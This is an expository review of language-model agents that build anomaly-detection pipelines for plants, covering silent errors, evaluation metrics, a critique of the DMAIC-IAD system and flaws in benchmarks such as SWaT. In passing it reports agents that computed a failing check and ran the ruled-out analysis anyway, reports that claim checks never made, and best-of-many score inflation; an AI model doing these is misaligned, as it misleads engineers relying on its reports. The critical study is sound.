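# Reliability and verification of language-model agents in industrial data analysis

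## What a data-analysis agent does in a plant and how its errors are counted

Factories, power stations and process plants record more data than their engineers can read. Sensors log vibration, temperature and pressure, cameras photograph parts on the line, and maintenance systems keep years of work orders. Anomaly detection means searching these records for departures from normal behaviour, which may indicate a fault or defect. Someone usually has to load the data, clean them, choose a detection method, run it and report the result. Engineers call this sequence a pipeline.

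Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* that plants still build most data-analysis pipelines by hand, one for each situation. They note that a single steel-plate line may need separate pipelines for surface images, equipment readings and its communication network. Language-model agents could take over much of this work. An agent here is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as calling tools or writing and running code.

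Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to build a program that predicts faults, wear or remaining life from machine records. They then tested the program on machines or operating conditions the agent had never seen. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, removed on average 43% of the error of a simple, untuned baseline across 24 public datasets. All 58 of its programs ran to completion, but five predicted worse than the baseline. Those five returned numbers that looked usable, and their failure showed only when the predictions were compared with hidden measurements. A silent error is a wrong result of this kind, which arrives in normal form with no sign that anything failed.

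### One pump, from question to report

Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether a cooling-water pump is failing. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists pumps among the machines that its benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) does not yet cover. But a pump's shaft rotates on bearings, which are among the best-studied parts in the field.

The agent first has to translate "the cooling-water pump" into a sensor name in the plant's database. If it asks for a name that does not exist, the query fails and the program stops. If it picks the sensor on the standby pump, every later step runs normally but uses data from the wrong machine. Data from the right machine can also be useless. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which an operator asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The chiller's power reading had been zero for the preceding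 days because the machine was off, so the correct answer is that the data do not support a forecast, even though an agent could still produce one.

The agent then cleans the data. A stray word in a column of numbers will halt the program, but a wrong sampling rate will not. In one bearing case from *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), the shaft turns at 1,796 revolutions per minute and a sensor takes 12,000 samples per second. Each window of 4,096 samples therefore covers about a third of a second, or ten turns of the shaft. Damage to each part of the bearing (the outer race, inner race, balls or cage) raises vibration at that part's characteristic frequency. If the agent enters 24,000 samples per second by mistake, every frequency in the analysis doubles, and the peaks from a damaged race appear at frequencies the diagnosis does not check.

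A distorted signal is even harder to handle well. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (2026) describes a monitoring system that found no fault in a gearbox but rated this conclusion unreliable because the vibration signal was badly distorted. The system recommended inspecting the sensors first. A pipeline that smooths over the distortion and reports "no fault found" presents the gearbox as healthy when its condition is unknown.

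Then the agent picks a detector. Some detectors refuse data with gaps, which stops the run. Others will learn without complaint from a history that includes the weeks when the bearing was already worn, and afterwards treat wear as normal. The detector gives each stretch of data a score, and the agent must set a threshold above which a score counts as an anomaly. An empty list of reference scores crashes this step. A limit in millimetres per second, applied to readings in inches per second, passes through it and sits about 25 times too high. (How to choose a threshold well depends on how rare faults are, which is a subject of its own.)

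The code that connects these steps can fail because a software library is missing. It can also run without errors but interpret the anomaly scores in reverse, since some detection libraries give anomalies high scores and others low ones. When the agent writes its report at the end, a missing results file is a harmless failure, but it is dangerous for the report to claim a check the agent never made.

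Agents are good at repairing crashes because a crash comes with an error message. In the system of Yu and colleagues, the program that writes the code feeds each error message back to the language model, which revises the script until it runs or the limit on attempts is reached. The errors involving the standby pump and the doubled frequencies produce no message. Repairing crashes therefore lets more analyses finish and raises the share of the remaining errors that are silent.

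### Planning ahead or looking after each step

A plan-then-execute agent fixes its sequence of steps before it carries out the first one, while a step-by-step agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Patel and colleagues built both. In the first, a planner breaks the request into a graph of dependent steps for later execution. In the second, a supervising agent loops through thinking, acting and observing. For the pump, the difference matters when the cleaning step turns up a distorted signal. A fixed plan continues to the detector unless its author foresaw the problem, whereas a step-by-step agent has a chance to choose a different next step.

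An agent may continue with an analysis even after a preliminary check has ruled it out. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 simulated quality-control tasks in which some preliminary checks fail by design. In a typical check, the measuring gauge passes if it accounts for no more than 30% of the variation in the study and can tell at least five categories apart. If it fails, later analyses of its measurements mean little, even if the arithmetic is correct. At matched points in the workflow, the agents took the right route in 92% of cases when the evidence allowed them to continue, but in 19% when it required them to stop or divert. In 174 of the errors, the trace (the stored record of an agent's plan, tool calls, code and intermediate results) shows that the agent correctly computed the failing value and then ran the analysis that the value ruled out.

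That 19% is a strict count, because it treats a forbidden computation as an error even when the final report leaves the result out. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that in 47% of them the agent acted on invalid evidence at such points, with an interval from 31% to 61%. Telling GPT-6 Astra that stopping was acceptable raised its accuracy from 23% to 79% where it should have stopped or diverted, but lowered it from 82% to 67% where it should have continued. The problem therefore lies partly in the instructions.

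### Advice, alarm and safety function

The consequences of a silent error depend on how the agent's answer is used. TechTarget, a business technology publisher, suggests that buyers ask whether an agent is recommending, routing, monitoring or acting. It says that today's industrial agents mostly coordinate work around machines rather than control them.

An analysis of the pump can be used in three quite different ways, as advice, as an alarm or as a safety function. Advice goes to an engineer, who can compare the vibration spectrum with last month's and decide whether to open the casing. An alarm goes to an operator, who must respond promptly, often with little time to examine the analysis behind it. False alarms distract operators, and those who see too many learn to discount them. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there without waiting for human judgement, as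 when a protection system shuts the pump down at a dangerous level of vibration. An inverted score in a piece of advice may lead to an unnecessary inspection, or to a missed fault that the next routine check catches. The same mistake in a safety function could leave a failing pump running, or shut down a healthy one and the process that depends on it.

The experiments described so far test analysis and advice. Peng and colleagues state that every action in their tasks is a computation on generated data inside a closed software container, and they warn against using a score on their benchmark to justify removing qualified human review.

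### What each measure counts

The execution success rate is the share of generated programs that run to the end, whether or not their results are right. It reflects the pump errors that stop the program, such as the non-existent sensor name, the stray word in a column of numbers or the missing library, but not the silent ones.

The task completion rate is the share of tasks that a grader judges the agent to have completed. Patel and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, and give it the agent's trace and an expert's description of what a good answer contains. The judge can detect the wrong pump if the description names the right one. It will probably miss an inverted score unless the trace contains evidence of the error.

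Two further measures are used to evaluate the detector itself, and both require data with labeled faults. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags.

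The two can rank a pair of detectors in opposite order. Take an invented record of 1,010 hours from the pump, of which 10 are faulty and 1,000 normal, and two detectors, each at a strict and a loose threshold:

| Detector and threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 6 | 4 | 40 | 60% | 13% |
| A, loose | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 9% |
| B, strict | 6 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
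| B, loose | 10 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 2% |

AUROC compares the share of faulty hours caught with the share of normal hours that raise false alarms. With straight lines drawn between the settings, detector A scores about 0.96 and B about 0.90. For AUPRC, one can weight the precision at each setting by the recall gained there, which gives A about 0.11 and B about 0.46. The 40 false alarms at A's strict setting barely lower its AUROC because they are only 4% of the normal hours, but they sharply lower its AUPRC because they far outnumber the six hits. Neither ranking is wrong. A maintenance crew that can follow up only a handful of warnings would want B at its strict setting, while a plant that must catch every faulty hour would choose A, which raises 100 false alarms in doing so, compared with B's 500.

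The gap also appears in real results. On a graph dataset named enron, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.932 and an AUPRC of 0.011 for their system. A competing system with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance level) had an AUPRC of 0.002 on the same data, so 0.011 is better than guessing but still far too low for a usable list of alarms. A stripped-down version of their system had an AUROC of 0.116, so far below chance that reversing its scores would have produced a good ranking. An inverted sign in the code is one possible explanation.

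Both areas summarise performance across all possible thresholds. An agent's detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still never raise an alarm, because the one threshold the agent wrote into the program has the wrong units.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each of which is correct 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any single error spoils the result, the chance of a correct analysis is 0.98^10, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it drops to about 60%. For the whole analysis to be correct 95% of the time, each step would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time.

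The formula is a useful warning but a crude model. An agent that notices and repairs a mistake does better than the formula predicts. Errors are also correlated, since one wrong sampling rate corrupts every frequency computed after it. The tasks in PHMForge require about five tools on average, and the best agent solved 80.8% of the tasks, which would mean roughly 96% success per tool call if calls failed independently. But Li, Feng and colleagues traced most failures to correct calls made in the wrong order or to agents that stopped too early. A success rate per call cannot capture these failures because they do not belong to any single step.

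### Succeeding every time

A plant will ask the same kind of question about its pumps every week, so it matters whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called pass^k: the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. To estimate pass^k for one task, testers run it n times, count the c successes, and calculate what fraction of all possible selections of k runs contains only successes:

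pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, only one of the five possible sets of four runs has no failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.2.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, equals p^k if each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The best agent in AssetOpsBench completed 65% of its tasks. At that rate, four independent attempts would all succeed about 18% of the time, while at least one would succeed more than 98% of the time. These two figures are calculated, not measured. Patel and colleagues argue that industry should care about the stricter figure, pass^k, because operators cannot keep rerunning an agent until it succeeds, though their own headline results are for single attempts.

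It is also probably too low, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves 65 tasks in a hundred and never solves the other 35 has an average of 65%, and its pass^4 is also 65%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 simulated office and customer-service tasks 20 times. Successes and failures clustered in certain tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, its chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 0.03%, but the measured figure was 47.5%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 17.6% of tasks.

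An agent that handles a given analysis well may keep doing so for a long time. But if it misreads the data from the engineer's pump, it may well misread them again on the second and third run, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that the answer is right. A steady average also does not guarantee steady results on one machine. When Chen and colleagues repeated their whole experiment, no agent's overall score moved by more than 1.2 points, yet two runs of the same agent on a single dataset could differ by more than 30 points.

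## DMAIC-IAD: choosing a plan before any code runs

An agent that picks a poor method for an analysis may well pick it again on the next run. DMAIC-IAD, published by Yu and colleagues in June 2026, aims to improve the choice of method. Its planning agent writes ten different plans, a small trained model scores them, and only the highest-scoring plan becomes code. The name combines DMAIC (define, measure, analyse, improve, control), an established procedure for improving quality in factories, with the initials of industrial anomaly detection.

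### From a request to a program

The system has one stage for each letter of DMAIC. Yu and colleagues illustrate the stages with photographs of tiles from MVTec AD, a public collection of images of defect-free and defective products.

In the "define" stage, a consultant agent draws keywords from the user's request and searches academic papers and the web. It condenses the results into a standard operating procedure (SOP) that describes the scenario, lists the steps in order and recommends methods. A data inspector then reads a few samples along with simple counts, such as the number of distinct labels, and writes a data profile that gives the data type, task type and any missing values. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

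The planner, which runs on GPT-5 mini, uses the SOP and the profile to write ten candidate plans. Each plan specifies exactly one method for preparing the data, one for extracting features and one for detecting anomalies, with settings for each. Every new plan must differ from the earlier ones in at least one method, so changing only the settings is not enough. One plan for the tiles cuts each photograph into overlapping squares of 128 by 128 pixels and feeds them to a neural network already trained on a large general set of images. It then applies a detector called PatchCore, which stores the network's output for defect-free products and scores each new square by its distance from the closest stored example.

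After the scoring model picks a plan, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a Python program for it. Its instructions require it to follow the plan strictly and list many known causes of crashes, such as setting a certain parameter below 1 for one detector. A few other rules are meant to prevent errors that wouldn't crash the program. One forbids merging the training and test data and splitting them again, because test samples could then end up in the training data and make the detector look better than it is. If the program crashes, it goes through the system's repair loop.

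The system also stores finished SOPs and profiles for reuse. It looks up a profile by the dataset's schema (roughly, its columns and their types) and skips the inspection if it finds a match. This saves time, but a plant's sensor table usually keeps the same columns from month to month while its missing values change, so a reused profile could describe last month's missing values.

### How the scoring model works

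For a plan π_k and a description r of the scenario, the model predicts a score:

ŷ_k = MLP(E(π_k) ⊕ E(r)) ≈ λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + … + λ_Mμ_M

E is an existing encoder that turns text into a list of numbers, and ⊕ joins the two lists end to end. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network and the only part that Yu and colleagues trained. On the right, each μ is a performance measure from earlier runs and each λ is its weight. They call the whole thing a "Judge Model", but it outputs a single number and is not an LLM judge.

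The training data came from one dataset of each type: optdigits (tables), MSL (time series), weibo (graphs, which record links between items) and screw (images). The planner wrote 50 plans for each dataset, and running them all gave 200 pairs of plan and result. None of the four datasets appears in the main test.

The formula has no term for the data. If two plants describe their problem in the same words, the same plan gets the same score at both, even if one plant is missing half its readings. The data profile can affect a score only through the wording of the plans.

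The training set is also less varied than one might expect from 200 examples. If each dataset had a single description, the network saw only four, one per data type. It could learn which plans work on photographs of screws, but not how the best plan changes with the product, because it had no second set of images to learn from.

The idea of choosing a detector from past results predates DMAIC-IAD. *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (2020) uses a table of each detector's performance on past datasets to pick a detector for new, unlabelled data. Trial runs alone cannot settle that choice, because without labels there is no way to tell which detector's list of suspected outliers is right. This seems a better reason for having a scoring model than the one Yu and colleagues stress, which is the resources that trial runs use.

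According to *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2022), past experience helps only if the new task resembles at least some of the old ones, and the best sign of resemblance is that the same detectors do well on both. The paper's method estimates performance from the internal workings of trained detectors, whereas DMAIC-IAD compares texts.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, also predict results before running code, and they assembled 18,438 comparisons between pairs of solutions. DMAIC-IAD draws on only 200 results, but the 50 plans for each dataset can be paired in 1,225 ways, which gives up to 4,900 comparisons in total, so the gap in size is smaller than it looks. How each system uses its predictions matters more than this gap. Zheng and colleagues' agent checks its predictions in a predict-then-verify loop, and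 they report that it converged six times faster than agents relying on execution and performed 6% better. DMAIC-IAD runs only the winning plan and does not try the other nine if the result is poor.

### The two rival systems

The main comparison is with AD-AGENT and AutoIAD, two earlier systems that also build detection programs from a request.

*AD-AGENT* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of agents that uses existing software libraries for tables, graphs and time series. One agent selects a library and a detector, another looks up the documentation, and a third writes the code. A reviewer then runs the code on synthetic samples generated by a language model. This catches missing parameters and wrong import names, but it cannot show whether the detector finds real faults. An optional evaluator measures that when the user has labels, so it stays off in the common case of a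 single unlabelled dataset.

One of their own results shows the difference. On the cardio dataset, the DevNet detector had an AUROC of 0.0323, so reversing its scores would have given almost 0.97. AD-AGENT's optimizer, which tunes a detector's settings, improved eight of the ten detectors on that dataset but left DevNet at 0.0323.

Yang and colleagues report that code generated by AD-AGENT ran without error in 100% of cases for tables, 91.1% for graphs and 90.0% for time series. When Yu and colleagues ran AD-AGENT, its execution success rate was 42.76%. The results are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues tested fixed pairs of dataset and detector and excluded a graph detector that failed to import. Still, the large gap suggests that execution success depends heavily on the tasks and the software setup. AD-AGENT's project page, USC FORTIS's *LLM-Driven Research Engineering*,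 now lists evaluation on real data as well as on synthetic samples. USC Viterbi describes PyOD 3, a new version of one of the underlying libraries, which has more than 60 detectors, including some for images, and a layer through which AI agents can run an analysis.

*AutoIAD* (Ji, Hu and Zhou, 2025) handles only images. Its manager agent assigns work to four others, which prepare the data, load them, design a model and train it. The manager checks each result and returns faulty work with comments, and a knowledge base supplies templates and advice. Ji, Hu and Zhou report a success rate of 88.3% on the 15 product types of MVTec AD.

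That figure counts completed stages. The agents finished 53 of 60, with four stages for each of 15 products. Only six products ended with an AUROC above zero. The average AUROC of 63.69% includes two products that scored zero and excludes seven that had no score. A real AUROC of zero would mean that the detector ranked every defective item below every sound one, so the zeros probably reflect failed calculations. Ji and colleagues give this explanation for the zero in one of their other tests. A run that scores zero, or exactly 0.5, still counts as completing all four stages.

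Removing the manager lowered the success rate only from 88.3% to 83.3%, but it cut the average AUROC from 63.69% to 35.01%. Three of the eight scores in the lower average are zeros, so part of the drop probably comes from broken calculations rather than poorer detection.

### What each stage adds

Yu and colleagues tested DMAIC-IAD on eight public datasets, two of each type: vertebral and arrhythmia (tables), PSM and SWaT (time series), books and enron (graphs), and metal nut and tile (images). SWaT comes from a water plant, but the tests don't show how closely such datasets resemble the records of a working plant. Each AUROC is the average of five runs. The last column of the table below is the unweighted mean of those averages, calculated here from the published results.

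| Version | Programs that ran | Time (s) | Tokens | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.19% | 298 | 20,467 | 0.829 |
| Without plan scoring | 77.23% | 154 | 14,868 | 0.667 |
| Without SOP | 69.33% | 220 | 16,867 | 0.548 |
| Planner and executor alone | 53.90% | 125 | 13,446 | 0.534 |
| AD-AGENT | 42.76% | 58 | 7,892 | 0.584 (six datasets) |
| AutoIAD | 74.36% | 108 | 96,906 | 0.767 (two datasets) |

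Plan scoring raised the execution success rate by less than one percentage point, but it raised the mean AUROC by 0.16. On SWaT, the AUROC was 0.839 for the full system, 0.602 without scoring and 0.500 without the SOP. Scoring therefore improves the choice of method far more than the chance that the code runs. This is expected, because the scoring model learned to predict detection results, and the repair loop handles crashes whichever plan is chosen. Judging the scoring model by execution success alone would miss most of its benefit.

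The benefit of scoring appears to depend on the SOP. With the SOP, scoring raised the mean AUROC from 0.667 to 0.829. Without it, the version with scoring reached 0.548, compared with 0.534 for the planner and executor alone, which also lacked the data profile. On four of the eight datasets, this version with scoring did worse than the planner and executor alone. A scoring model can only choose among the plans it receives, and without the SOP, few of those plans may have been good.

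It is less clear which part of the SOP accounts for the system's performance. The consultant's instructions already recommend PatchCore and similar methods for MVTec-type images. The planner's instructions mention metal nut, tile, PSM and SWaT by name, next to lists of suitable methods. Part of the performance may therefore come from advice that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand for well-known test data, and a plant with a new kind of product would not have that advice. Removing the consultant removes both its hand-written recommendations and the literature found by search, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

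The data inspector had similar help. Its profile of the tile data lists 33 sound and 84 defective images in the test set, counts that a plant still looking for its defects would not have.

All four versions of DMAIC-IAD fix a plan before execution, so the experiment measures how much a better plan helps but cannot show whether planning ahead works better than deciding step by step. In AssetOpsBench, deciding step by step worked better.

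### The headline gain

Yu and colleagues report that DMAIC-IAD improves on AD-AGENT and AutoIAD by an average of 37.76%. This number is hard to reproduce from their results. Dividing DMAIC-IAD's AUROC by its rival's on each dataset and averaging the eight ratios gives a gain of 35.0%. Dividing DMAIC-IAD's mean AUROC (0.829) by the mean of its rivals (0.630) gives 31.76%, which differs from the published figure in one digit. The published figure could plausibly be a typing error, though nothing confirms this.

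A percentage gain in AUROC is a generous measure of improvement because random guessing already scores 0.5. The largest of the eight gains, 86.4%, is on the enron dataset, where AD-AGENT scored 0.5000. Without enron, the average gain falls to 27.7%.

Competing systems also scored higher in their original tests than in the rerun. On the tile images, AutoIAD scored 0.734 in the rerun but 0.899 in the test by Ji and colleagues, well above DMAIC-IAD's 0.704. On the metal nut images, it scored 0.800 in the rerun and 0.855 in the original test, close to DMAIC-IAD's 0.872. The original figures seem to come from single runs, so they should not simply replace the rerun figures, but they make DMAIC-IAD's lead on images doubtful.

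DMAIC-IAD can be compared more plainly with standard detectors that use no agent. On vertebral, a one-class support vector machine (a method that draws a boundary around normal data) scored 0.968, slightly above DMAIC-IAD's 0.962. DMAIC-IAD was far ahead on SWaT, where a standard neural network for time series scored only 0.502, so the case for using it is much stronger when a standard detector fails.

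### Scores of exactly one half

Without the SOP, the average AUROC over five runs was exactly 0.5000 on three of the eight datasets (PSM, SWaT and metal nut). Ordinary runs would rarely produce that average on one dataset, let alone three. A detector that gives every sample the same score always gets 0.5, because ties count as half, so these programs most likely ran but detected nothing.

Crashed programs are another possible explanation. A program that crashes has no AUROC, so an average over five runs must leave it out, replace it or give it a stand-in value, and a stand-in of 0.5 would produce the same figures. Either way, the fall on SWaT from 0.839 to 0.500 looks more like a program that did not work at all than a planner that chose a slightly worse method. Counting the distinct scores before writing the report would catch this without labels.

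One pair of values in the results also looks misplaced. The version without scoring has an AUROC of 0.7043 and an AUPRC of 0.9181 on metal nut, the same values the full system has on tile. Yu and colleagues repeat the tile values elsewhere in the paper, so the metal nut entry is more likely to be the mistake. A separate metal nut test with only one candidate plan, and so nothing to choose between, gave 0.6953 and 0.8329. Using that AUROC instead changes the mean AUROC without scoring by only 0.001, which does not affect the conclusion about scoring.

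### When the scoring model picks badly

On the tile images, the plan that the model chose had an AUROC of 0.704, while the average candidate reached 0.787. A random pick would have done better on average. The AUPRC was worse too, at 0.918 against 0.959. (Both figures sound high, but 72% of the test images are defective, so guessing would already give an AUPRC of about 0.72.)

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to tiles being a texture, unlike the data the model learned from. They suspect that the model encoded strong and weak plans too similarly to tell them apart. This fits the condition that a new task must resemble an old one, since the only images used to build the training set were of screws. The system doesn't measure that resemblance, so it went ahead with the tile plan as it would with any other.

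The metal nut result also depends heavily on the width of the network. DMAIC-IAD scored 0.695 on this dataset with a single plan. Scoring raised that to 0.872 at the default width of 128, but only to 0.747 at a width of 64. If Yu and colleagues chose the default because of this comparison, metal nut is no longer an independent test.

### Three errors in one example

The tile example contains mistakes that would not make the code crash. The SOP recommends calibrating the system with inspiration from the ATLAS Tile Calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles at CERN. The search presumably found it through the keyword "tile". The SOP also recommends techniques for generating surface textures in computer graphics, which the search probably found in a similar way.

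The consultant should have caught this by checking whether each search result was about surface inspection. Its instructions discourage such a check because they require it to base the SOP primarily on the search results and to leave out precautions. Later stages are unlikely to catch such an error, since the scoring model does not receive the SOP and the repair loop responds only to failed programs. In the published example, the error did no harm because the planner left the calorimeter out of the plan.

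The second error is that the data profile classes the task as supervised, meaning that the detector learns from labelled examples of both sound and defective tiles. All 230 training images show sound tiles, and the text of the paper correctly calls the task unsupervised. The data inspector should have caught this error, because under its instructions, data with one class in training and two in the test count as anomaly detection. A few lines of code could apply that rule every time, without a language model.

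The planner chose PatchCore, which learns from sound examples only, so this mistake also stayed harmless. It could easily have spread to the code, because the agent that writes the code receives the supervised label as a setting. A classifier trained only on sound tiles would either fail to run or label every tile sound, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The consultant's instructions include a rule that corrects this mistake, but the version without the SOP has no consultant. The missing rule might explain the 0.5000 on metal nut, though nobody has tested this.

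The third problem is the alarm threshold in the plan itself. The plan sets it at the 99th percentile of scores for normal "tiles", then gives each photograph the highest score among its squares. If "tiles" here means the small squares, as it does elsewhere in the plan, 1% of normal squares will exceed the threshold. A photograph of 640 by 640 pixels, cut into squares of 128 pixels at steps of 64, yields 81 squares. If these were independent, a sound photograph would have a 1 − 0.99^81, or about 56%, chance of raising a false alarm. Because the squares overlap, they are not independent, and the real rate would be lower, but probably still well above 1%.

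AUROC cannot reveal this error because it does not depend on the threshold, and the scoring model would detect it only if similar wording was associated with poor results in its training data. Someone could find the error by running the finished program on a batch of defect-free tiles and counting the false alarms.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model can fail on unfamiliar data and that the system does not learn from new results as a plant changes. They also warn that the generated plans and code may contain wrong assumptions, and they call for domain experts to audit and validate each workflow before deployment. The tile example suggests that such an audit has to compare the documents with the data. Yu and colleagues describe the profile as a correct account of the task, and its mistake becomes obvious only when a reader compares the word "supervised" with the label counts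 a few lines below.

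## What anomaly-detection test datasets can and cannot show

The AUROC figures for DMAIC-IAD and competing methods all come from public datasets with labelled anomalies. The type and proportion of anomalies and the split between training and test records can all raise a score without making the detector better at finding faults in a plant.

### Where the anomalies come from

The SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) dataset comes from a small research plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant treats about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). The dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal running, then four days of staged attacks on the equipment and its communication links. Because the anomalies come from attacks rather than wear, a good score on SWaT is weak evidence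 that a detector would notice a bearing deteriorating over months.

Papers disagree on the number of attacks in SWaT. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) counts 36, while *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) counts 41 and notes that the dataset exists in two versions, with and without the first 30 minutes of start-up. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that the start and end of one labelled attack match no event in the official list. The effects of an attack can also appear minutes after it begins and continue after it stops, so a detector can score lower for correctly detecting that the plant has not yet recovered.

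The same paper reports that one attack lasted 598 minutes and each of the other 35 lasted less than 30. That attack therefore makes up at least 36% of all attack time. A detector that found only that attack would still catch more than a third of the anomalous records.

*Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) recommends that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark. The recommendation relies partly on a personal communication from Eamonn Keogh, a critic of time-series benchmarks, and the paper still reports SWaT results. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) identifies more specific flaws, including uncertain labels and an unrealistically high density of anomalies. These flaws make small differences between detectors hard to trust, but they are less likely to explain DMAIC-IAD's large lead over a standard neural network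 on SWaT.

PSM holds measurements from computer servers, not production machinery. It has one training segment and one test segment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) counted it as one series and declined to calculate a success rate from it. A result on PSM describes one installation, regardless of how many records the dataset contains.

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lists 5,354 images of 15 product types in MVTec AD, 1,258 of which show manufacturing defects. The training images show only sound products, so all the defective ones are in the test set. On the metal nut images, the version of DMAIC-IAD with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 had an AUPRC of 0.809. A detector that gives every image the same score would have this AUPRC if 93 of 115 test images were defective, and the collection has 93 defective metal nuts. On a production line, by contrast, the large majority of parts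 are normally sound.

ADBench is a collection of 57 datasets on which Han and colleagues compared 30 detectors. Many of its tables come from medicine, finance or web traffic. In several datasets built from images and text, an "anomaly" is an item from another category, and Han and colleagues removed some of these items so that they made up 5% of the data. The vertebral table, one of two used in the DMAIC-IAD tests, has 240 rows of spine and pelvis measurements, and 30 of those rows are anomalous. Yu and colleagues say the other table, arrhythmia, also comes from ADBench, but it is not among the 57 datasets that Han and colleagues list.

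### Point adjustment

Faults in time series usually last for a while, and researchers disagree about how much of a fault a detector must flag. Under a rule called point adjustment, one hit anywhere in an anomalous interval counts as detecting the whole interval. Take an invented record of 12 hours in which a pump is faulty from hour 4 to hour 9. The detector flags one faulty hour and one normal hour:

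| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After adjustment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before adjustment, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/6. The F1 score, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.25. After adjustment, precision is 6/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.92, although the detector's output has not changed.

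*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives a sensible reason for the rule, which is that an operator who receives one alarm can examine the surrounding data and find the rest of the fault. But the adjusted score gives the same credit for an alarm in hour 9 as for one in hour 4, when the operator could still have prevented damage. Random guessing can also score well. A detector that flags 1% of minutes at random has a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one minute of SWaT's 598-minute attack, and point adjustment would then credit it with detecting the whole attack.

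Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018, and Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors when results were adjusted this way. Lyu reproduced their result on artificial data, where random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.891. Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and Lyu tested eleven of them. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each, typically covering 0.34% of the record. Lyu counted a measure as failing on a series if random scores reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors.

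With a single random attempt, the replacements held up reasonably well. They came apart when Lyu kept only the best of several attempts:

| Measure | Fooled, 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |

When a series contains only one short anomaly, the AUROC of random scores varies widely around 0.5, so some attempts look excellent by luck. AUPRC stays low because almost all random alarms are false when anomalies are rare. AUPRC's advantage was smaller on some other datasets, and Lyu did not test SWaT. The finding still matters for agents because they can easily try dozens of pipelines. If an agent reports the best test score among them, some of its apparent skill may be luck, so the report should at least give the number of attempts.

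Li, Gong and Zhang (2026) show in *DQE* that a measure's result can depend on the range of thresholds it covers, so their own measure combines detection quality across all thresholds. This makes comparisons between detectors more consistent, but an operator still has to run the chosen detector at one threshold. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) concludes that the field has not yet agreed on an evaluation standard.

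### Label leakage and the vertebral result

Label leakage occurs when a detector has information about the test answers that it would not have in use. Someone may train it on labels that a plant would not have, or choose its settings using test scores. The detector's training data may also contain near-copies of test records. When a language model is involved, its own training data may include papers reporting which methods work on a public dataset.

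In time series, information leaks easily from training data into test data because neighbouring records are similar. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) uses 30,000 labelled SWaT records, 13,500 of them from attacks, and splits them so that each part has the same share of attack records. Unless such a split keeps every attack whole, records from the same attack can land in both training and test data, and the detector then only has to recognise an attack it was trained on. The paper also tests its detector on a second water system without retraining, which is a better check, although about 60% of those records come from attacks. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) offers a stricter split for water data that leaves out one type of attack at a time.

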